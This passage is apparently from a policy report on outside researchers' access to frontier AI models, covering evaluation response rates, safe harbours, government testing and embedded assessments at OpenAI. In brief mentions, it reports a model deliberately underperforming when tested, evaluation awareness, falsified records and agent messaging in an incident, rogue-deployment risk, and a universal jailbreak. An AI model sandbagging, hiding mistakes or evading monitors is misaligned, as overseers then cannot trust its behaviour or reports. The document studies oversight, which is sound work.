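OpenAI drew on METR's work in its own report on the incident. To find out whether companies usually respond to outside evaluations, Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, is its first author. The researchers narrowed the findings down as follows:

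| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

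Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had such a response. To count, a company had to document a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly credit the finding. The other 154 would include any faults that companies fixed quietly, which Brundage and colleagues report does happen with government testing. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the real response rate would be 57%. It is itself a problem that no one outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

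Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 led to binding action. The Belfer Center study recommends formal rules for how companies must respond to findings and how others verify the fixes, modelled on the rules in sectors such as medicines, transport and finance.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations can do harm by moving the burden of proof away from companies. Experts disagree widely about how to make advanced AI safe, so on this view the company ought to show that its system is safe. If evaluators have to show that it is dangerous instead, a lack of evidence of danger can be mistaken for evidence of safety. This is a good objection to treating a clean test as permission to release a model, but a weaker objection to outside access, because anyone checking a company's proof of safety would need access too.

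### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared soon after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations. As its title indicates, letting them in doesn't guarantee useful results. On METR's first two visits, the investigators were on site with hundreds of transcripts, but they couldn't say how much of what had happened those transcripts captured.

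Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Suppose a company claims that its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An evaluator could list every place the model runs and look for one without a monitor, which would disprove the claim. A general tour of the company might produce only impressions. However, a company can choose claims it expects to hold up, so evaluators also need some freedom to look for problems outside those claims.

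### The developers' case

A company can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and every additional person or connection with access gives a thief another way to get one. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Any of these could eventually help someone use the model as a weapon.

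Data that looks harmless can reveal parts of a model. Casper and colleagues give the example of products of weights and activations. If a researcher sees that an activation is 2 and its product with a weight is 1.4, the weight must be 0.7. With enough such figures, someone could rebuild part of the network. Trade secrets are even harder to protect, because a researcher who learns how a company filters its training data will still know it after the contract ends.

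The research can also produce dangerous knowledge. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, evaluators may need a version that doesn't refuse, and their notes may contain instructions they want to keep from others.

Supporting outside researchers takes time from a developer's few qualified staff. METR's visits occupied OpenAI researchers who were still investigating the same incident, and the company said at first that assembling the complete data would take substantial extra time. A developer couldn't do this for every university group that asked. Its own staff also know the systems better. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but don't replace it. An outsider with only a few days may mistake a known quirk for a discovery, which the developer then has to take time to correct.

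These are good reasons to limit who gets deep access and how, but they don't justify refusing it altogether. Developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. A team that knows its system well is still subject to shared assumptions and commercial pressure.

### Safeguards and what they can't yet do

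Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not prevent evaluations that matter for safety. Their framework, which the Royal United Services Institute published in May 2026, rates how severe each of the seven risks is for each of six types of access. It then suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles. Evaluators get only the access and data they need, for a limited time, and everyone plans assuming a breach will happen.

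Casper and colleagues describe several ways to put such principles into practice. A developer can give evaluators a mock model and mock data to experiment on, then run their finished tests on the real model and data. For work that needs full access, evaluators can use a secure room at the company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and laws that penalise leaks and conflicts of interest.

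Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy". One approach uses hardware that hides data even from whoever runs the machine, so that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Another computes on encrypted data, but this requires so much extra computation that it is hard to apply to very large models. Neither method proves by itself that the developer loaded the model that its staff or customers use.

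The safeguards have other gaps. Casper and colleagues consider building an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once an unsolved research problem. The severity ratings in the RUSI framework come from expert workshops and are only indicative. The framework covers closed models and excludes government testing.

Giving evaluators only the data they need reduces the risk of a leak and works well when everyone knows what to look for, but it makes unexpected discoveries less likely. The investigators at OpenAI began with transcripts selected for signs of the intrusion, and they learned about the falsified records only after receiving a broader set. A reasonable compromise is to let evaluators examine a broad set of records on the company's premises and restrict what they can take away.

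### Would open-weight models be enough?

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by studying models that anyone can download. They wouldn't need permission, and no company could veto their results. Their findings sometimes apply to closed models too. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had first developed on open models.

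Open models are therefore a good place to develop methods and to study behaviour that many models share. But someone still has to check that a result holds for the closed model, because results don't always carry over. When Wen and colleagues took a method developed on small open models and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Checking the attacks that did carry over required only ordinary black-box access, but checking a new way of reading a model's internals would require far more.

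Open models are least useful for questions about a particular company. A researcher could have studied every downloadable model in July 2026 without learning that hundreds of agents at OpenAI were exchanging messages.

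## What companies offer researchers and what governments require

Researchers who have no contract with a developer can still study its released models as paying customers. The companies' research programmes mostly make this access cheaper, and few let researchers see more of the model than customers can.

### Research credits

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes grants of $1,000 in API credits, and occasionally more, for research on safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority. Anthropic gets thousands of applications and reviews them once a month. It doesn't reply to the people it turns down, and it can refuse anyone for any reason.

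OpenAI's programme offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits, so someone who just misses the March review may have to wait until August.

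A $1,000 grant covers little safety testing. Catching a rare harmful answer can take 300,000 attempts, and the grant would pay a third of a cent for each. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits in its investigation at OpenAI, about 400 times the size of the grant.

Both programmes cover only public models. OpenAI lists interpretability among the topics it wants to support, but its API doesn't show a model's internal activity. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, and its credits don't cover the preview of fine-tuning on Amazon's cloud service.

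OpenAI's largest offer to academics is meant to help them use AI in research, not study it. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that participants get the company's most advanced models free through 2027 and can each invite four collaborators. The programme opened to 10,000 users at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

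What other companies offer researchers varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine developers, found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI. It lists a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year whose recipients may get access to the company's models, but its source for this is a third-party directory rather than Google.

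Some of the deepest access comes from companies with poor safety grades. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that received an F, publishes its models' weights and some intermediate training checkpoints. Anyone can use them to study how a behaviour developed during training, whereas a similar study of OpenAI's o3 needed the company's cooperation.

### When testing breaks the rules

Testing a model's safeguards requires trying to get past them, which can violate the developer's terms. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who circumvent safeguards may lose access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the company can suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation. Anthropic makes an exception for security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. A researcher can therefore use Claude to look for security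 flaws in their own software, but needs Anthropic's permission to attack Claude's safeguards.

The credit programmes don't relax these rules. OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic suggests its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding ways around its safeguards. It also suggests asking for an exemption from the usage policy, but only researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can do so.

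*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examines the policies of seven developers and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether images from its generator plagiarised existing work. The artist paid for each new account and soon lost hundreds of dollars.

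The paper doesn't show how common such bans were, because Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect researchers' anonymity. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But researchers couldn't count on loose enforcement, and some chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with people they knew. These observations come from conversations among people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred.

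### When a model disappears

Researchers can keep their accounts and still lose access to a model if the developer replaces it. If a second group then gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to the same version makes it harder for developers to report only their best test runs. The published terms of the two credit programmes include no promise to keep old models available.

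Governments can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Anyone in the middle of an experiment on it had to stop. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights don't face this problem.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue people for good-faith research. In the United States, it could otherwise try to sue them under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protection. The company would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

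The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which deals with account bans. The company would:

- make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research
- have independent reviewers consider research proposals
- run an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake
- not restrict research because the results might hurt the company

In return, researchers would have to follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They would test only the systems those rules cover, avoid harming users, and stop if they came across other people's private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

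One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, which companies have to decide on while the testing is still happening. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, give them access through the institution's account, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. However, if a company accepted only a few institutions, well-connected researchers would have the advantage again.

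The proposal also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each company made that decision itself, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company would have had little protection. Even a strong safe harbour would cover only civil claims. Some images are illegal to generate even as a test, and only governments can make exceptions to those laws.

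Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of it, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has since introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party does. The terms cover only the adopting company's own systems, and may exclude people who withhold findings until someone pays or who copy a model to build a competing product. CyberScoop named no frontier developer that had adopted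 it, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control over outside security research.

### Reporting flaws

A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw but doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, addresses this problem with a three-part proposal, which Stanford HAI explains in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce them and judge their urgency. Companies would offer legal and technical safe harbours. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass reports on to every developer that might be affected and keep a public record of how each responded.

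The centre is the most ambitious part. Models trained in similar ways often share flaws, but a researcher who finds a flaw may report it to only one company. A public record would also show which flaws companies had fixed without announcing it, which the Belfer Center's study could not determine.

Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, notes that the proposal also asks governments to favour AI systems open to outside evaluation when choosing which to buy. This would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate without obliging them to. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners.

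### What invited assessors may publish

Assessors with a contract can see more than customers do. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Meta said they had given outside testers a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also shows the chain of thought to testers who need it. Google DeepMind turned off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject. Two companies reported the length of their longest test, and both chose the option for two to three weeks, which is shorter than the EU code's 20 business days.

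In exchange, assessors give up some control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. In one, assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models, including individual checkpoints, count as confidential. An assessor who finds a fault in a checkpoint that is never released would need OpenAI's permission to describe it, even after a later version of the model goes on sale.

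OpenAI says it reviews assessors' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several have been published after such a review. METR said OpenAI's review of one report hadn't changed the report's conclusions. Anyone who tests the released model independently can publish without approval. Google DeepMind publishes high-level summaries of outside tests and has the final say on their content.

### The EU code and the AEF-1 standard

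The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it has the most detailed public rules on outside evaluators. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model for severe risks before release. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants.

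The code includes a form of safe harbour for the evaluators who get this access after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow conditions much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed, such as leaving user data alone and following the company's disclosure procedure. A researcher can therefore apply with a question of their own and publish the answer. But the company writes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough, and it doesn't have to give them access to the model's internals.

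The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access required depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. Their scale from AL1 to AL3 is meant to fill that gap. They still expect shared standards to reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms.

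### Testing by US agencies

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, because a company that declines to cooperate has reason to fear a government order.

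Little else is known about how the framework operates. In early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests are rigorous or what result would delay a model.

Thirty days is about as long as the EU code's 20 business days, but access 30 days before release can still come late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad use inside the company. A government that first sees such a model a month before release would miss part of the period in which the model could cause harm inside the company.

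The June dispute may also have made independent security researchers more cautious. Anthropic had brought in a well-known expert on software flaws to assess concerns Amazon had raised about its models. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration portrayed the expert as a "radical Democrat", and people in the field began to ask whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. A company's safe harbour would not protect researchers from that kind of pressure.

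### Testing by the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with developers. Its work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that government testing can give the public evidence it would otherwise lack. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public then had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies do not have to act on their testers' findings.

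The institute's access depends on US policy as well as the companies. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article was published.

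If US testing takes up most of the time before a launch, British testers may be able to test the model only once it is on sale. They could still examine it as customers, but without special access to its safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, details of how its monitors worked and the monitors' chain of thought, which made it easier to find weaknesses.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings from government testers stay internal because the testers prefer not to publish them in full. It named the US and British bodies as examples. There are good reasons to keep instructions for a cyberattack secret, but when testers don't disclose whether a safeguard failed, independent researchers can't check the test or build on it.

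### Proposed laws on evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. The law's usefulness to independent researchers would depend on who could qualify as an outside tester and whether those testers could publish.

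On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

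Without licensing, a company could meet a testing requirement by hiring an inexperienced or friendly evaluator. But strict licensing could limit the work to the few established groups that already do most of it, and exclude a university team with an unusual method. A law could reduce both risks by requiring licences for tests used to decide whether a company has complied, and protecting anyone who does other research in good faith.

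States are considering their own rules. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, has endorsed an Illinois bill that would require audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Such audits could reveal violations, but an auditor who checks compliance has less freedom than a researcher who can ask whether the policy itself is adequate.

### Who gains access from public rules

The table compares the main arrangements for closed models, including the companies' own.

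| Arrangement | Who gets access | When | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credits | Applicants the company approves | After release | Their own findings, within the company's policies |
| Testing contract | Assessors the company invites | Usually before release | At OpenAI, findings it has approved |
| EU code | Evaluators who meet the company's published criteria | After release, with separate tests before it | After release, their findings, with protection from retaliation |
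| US framework | US government agencies | Up to 30 days before release | No known duty to publish |
| British testing | Government staff | Before release, if the company agrees | Some findings, while others stay internal |

So far, public rules have mainly widened access for governments and for assessors whom developers choose. The EU code's provision for testing after release is the main exception, but it is voluntary and lets the company choose the researchers. None of these arrangements gives university groups, even those that can meet strict security conditions, the right to study a closed model's internals or an unreleased checkpoint. A law could create such a right by having an independent body select the researchers, as Shevlane suggested in 2022.

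## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Outside testing of frontier models used to mean a short check of a nearly finished product. In 2025, Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still found evidence that the version it tested deliberately underperformed and was strongly aware of being evaluated. But an evaluator who sees only one late version can't find out how such behavior arose, or whether the company's staff would notice it in a model they use every day.

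One arrangement went a little further. OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst possible misuse of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI changed the final tests in response to their advice, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But the experts were still judging a method that OpenAI had chosen.

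### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined companies instead of single models. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it at intervals, whatever the companies' release schedules. The pilot had four steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. They also told METR how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast the technology was improving.
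2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as a notice and made only minor corrections and additions in response. This gave METR more independence than some earlier contracts, which had required it to submit its reports for approval. The arrangement also let METR reach a conclusion about the industry that no system card could support: the companies' agents couldn't yet create a rogue deployment that would be very hard to shut down.

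METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the release of its information, so readers know which four companies stayed but not whether any others withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It found no such cases beyond those marked in the report, but readers have to rely on its judgement.

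METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected the report. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about which developer is safest.

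### Looking inside a training run

METR's pilot mostly concerned models the companies were already using. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposed that outsiders also study how training shapes a model, and described three kinds of assessment.

In a checkpoint evaluation, an outside evaluator tests versions of the model saved at different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the results, or give the evaluator access to the checkpoints. Access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on a surprising result with a new test.

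In a data inspection, an outside evaluator studies what the developer trained the model on, including the tasks and the rewards. This can show whether a fault has one source or many. If one bad dataset taught a model to deceive, the developer can remove it, but the remedy is much less obvious if hundreds of tasks each reward deception slightly.

A process review covers the developer's decisions. Staff may repeatedly see a worrying behaviour in training, add corrective examples and carry on. Each correction may be sensible, but together they select for a model that no longer shows the signs the staff were watching for. Someone who inspected only the final data could miss that history, so Apollo wants developers to record what they saw and how they responded.

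These assessments can take place while training continues, so they needn't delay a release as tests of the final model do. Getting started is harder, because developers are reluctant to share such sensitive material with outsiders who haven't shown that they can use it well, and outsiders can't learn to use it well without access. Apollo suggested starting with an old training run, or with the data from a short stretch between two checkpoints that behave differently.

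### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. According to Apollo Research, the commitment covered training, evaluation and deployment, and the companies presented embedded evaluators as the first step towards pacing AI development. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported the idea.

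Employee-level access would often let outside evaluators who notice something odd look at the records or ask the person who did the work, as employees can. Without it, they usually have to know what to request and then wait for permission, as METR's investigators at OpenAI had to in August, when the first transcripts they received proved incomplete.

The AI Evaluator Forum answered the promises with an open letter on 18 September. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main conditions:

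- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, with protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

Access to the board matters because the managers who run a project may have the most to lose from a bad report. Without the last condition, a company could give one group excellent access and still learn little about risks that the group doesn't study.

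The letter came from organisations, including METR, that stood to gain work and influence from embedded evaluation. That doesn't make its conditions unreasonable, since most of the conditions would also protect the public from an evaluator who was too close to the company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what the company's staff feel able to say. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three were involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

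On 8 October the researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that comments about the dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), an AFP report, says the researchers accused OpenAI of dismissing them for their warnings.

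The two sides disagree about the researchers' conduct and about OpenAI's motive. Outsiders can't easily settle either question, because the accusation concerns confidential material. But even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, their dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators. A colleague who doesn't know exactly what they did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss would reduce that fear and help a company punish real leaks fairly.

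### What evaluators may publish

In the September promises, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

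The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. As precautions, they were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work and whether to keep evaluators embedded at one company out of the others until they had finished.

Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and evaluators may hesitate to pursue an embarrassing lead. A ban on working at two companies at once would weaken one of the main arguments for outside evaluators, that they can use the same scarce expertise across the industry. An organisation could send a separate team to each company, but it would need more specialists and might have to stop those teams from sharing what they learn.

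In the open letter, the evaluators had already asked for freedom to publish. Apollo Research had explained in July how companies could protect their secrets without keeping outsiders away. Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a company can let an evaluator study examples on the company's machines and limit how much data leaves. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit in a sentence or two, and companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect them. Apollo points out that chip manufacturers already handle designs from competing customers.

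Redaction is hardest when the finding is itself something the company wants to keep secret. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a particular way of rewarding fast work taught a model to hide its mistakes. The company may regard that reward as a trade secret, but readers can't judge the finding without knowing about it. Another person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The evaluator could publish a more general statement, such as "one of the rewards encouraged concealment", which would warn the public but teach other developers less about how to avoid the problem.

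### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR were already well known for testing frontier models. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

The table draws on Transluce's own announcement and on OpenAI's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

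| Assessor | Question | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and what did existing tests miss? | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
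| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with the raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | The model's internals, which Goodfire studies with its own software |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

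Goodfire's work is the furthest from an independent assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That matters because, as Apollo's July proposal suggests, the public most needs outsiders for the faults that a developer has little commercial reason to look for, since it already has good reason to pay for help with debugging. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer.

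Apollo and Transluce have explained their terms in some detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Public results | Two reports | One report |
| Unreleased models | Access to selected ones | Access to at least one, but no published results about it |
| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

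Six people working for four months gives Apollo roughly 500 person-days, compared with about 18 on site for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo could use the extra time to design new tests, repeat them and follow up unexpected results, if it can get the material it needs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of daily working conditions. From early December, Transluce's team works at OpenAI and can use some of its own tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which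 will receive the unredacted report.

Transluce retains editorial control of its report, an improvement on OpenAI's older contracts, which required assessors to get written approval to publish. But the rule on unreleased models removes much of what the public could gain from having evaluators inside the company. If Transluce finds that a model used only by OpenAI staff is deceiving those staff, it can tell the committee but can't publish the result. If the model were released, outsiders would probably discover the fault eventually.

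Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team saw a warning sign in training and ignored it. If Apollo finds the same thing in the records, it can report it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm a story that makes OpenAI look bad. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it works poorly for decisions that nobody wrote down.

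### The right to disclose limits

If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect the evidence. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement. Transluce, under a similar arrangement, will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its work. It will document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

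Such disclosures let readers distinguish an evaluator who searched thoroughly and found nothing from one who couldn't. Suppose two evaluators both report no sign of deception. One read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random. The other asked for a random sample but received 200 that the company had selected. The first report is much stronger evidence, but without the disclosures the two could look the same.

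The right also gives a company some reason to cooperate, because a refusal may become public. But it can't replace the missing evidence, and a company may rather have a report mention its refusal than include what the request would have found. Evaluators also have to decide which limits are important enough to mention. METR mentioned redactions in its May report only where they were highly relevant, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may mention too few. Publishing a complete list of requests, as Transluce plans to do, leaves less to the evaluator's discretion.

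### Arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Less is public about the other developers that took part in METR's pilot. Anthropic hosted an embedded exercise in which METR tested the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated the exercise separately from the *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR used some of the findings in that report. Anthropic's larger promise of employee-level access was still under negotiation in October, when Reuters reported the dispute over publication.

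Google gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the same report. That took more trust than Google DeepMind's usual practice of keeping the final say on what the public learns from outside tests. But METR's pilot covered only one month, and temporary access to a model doesn't put an evaluator inside the company throughout training. Anthropic and OpenAI made the September promises that the open letter responded to.

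### The dispute of December 2026

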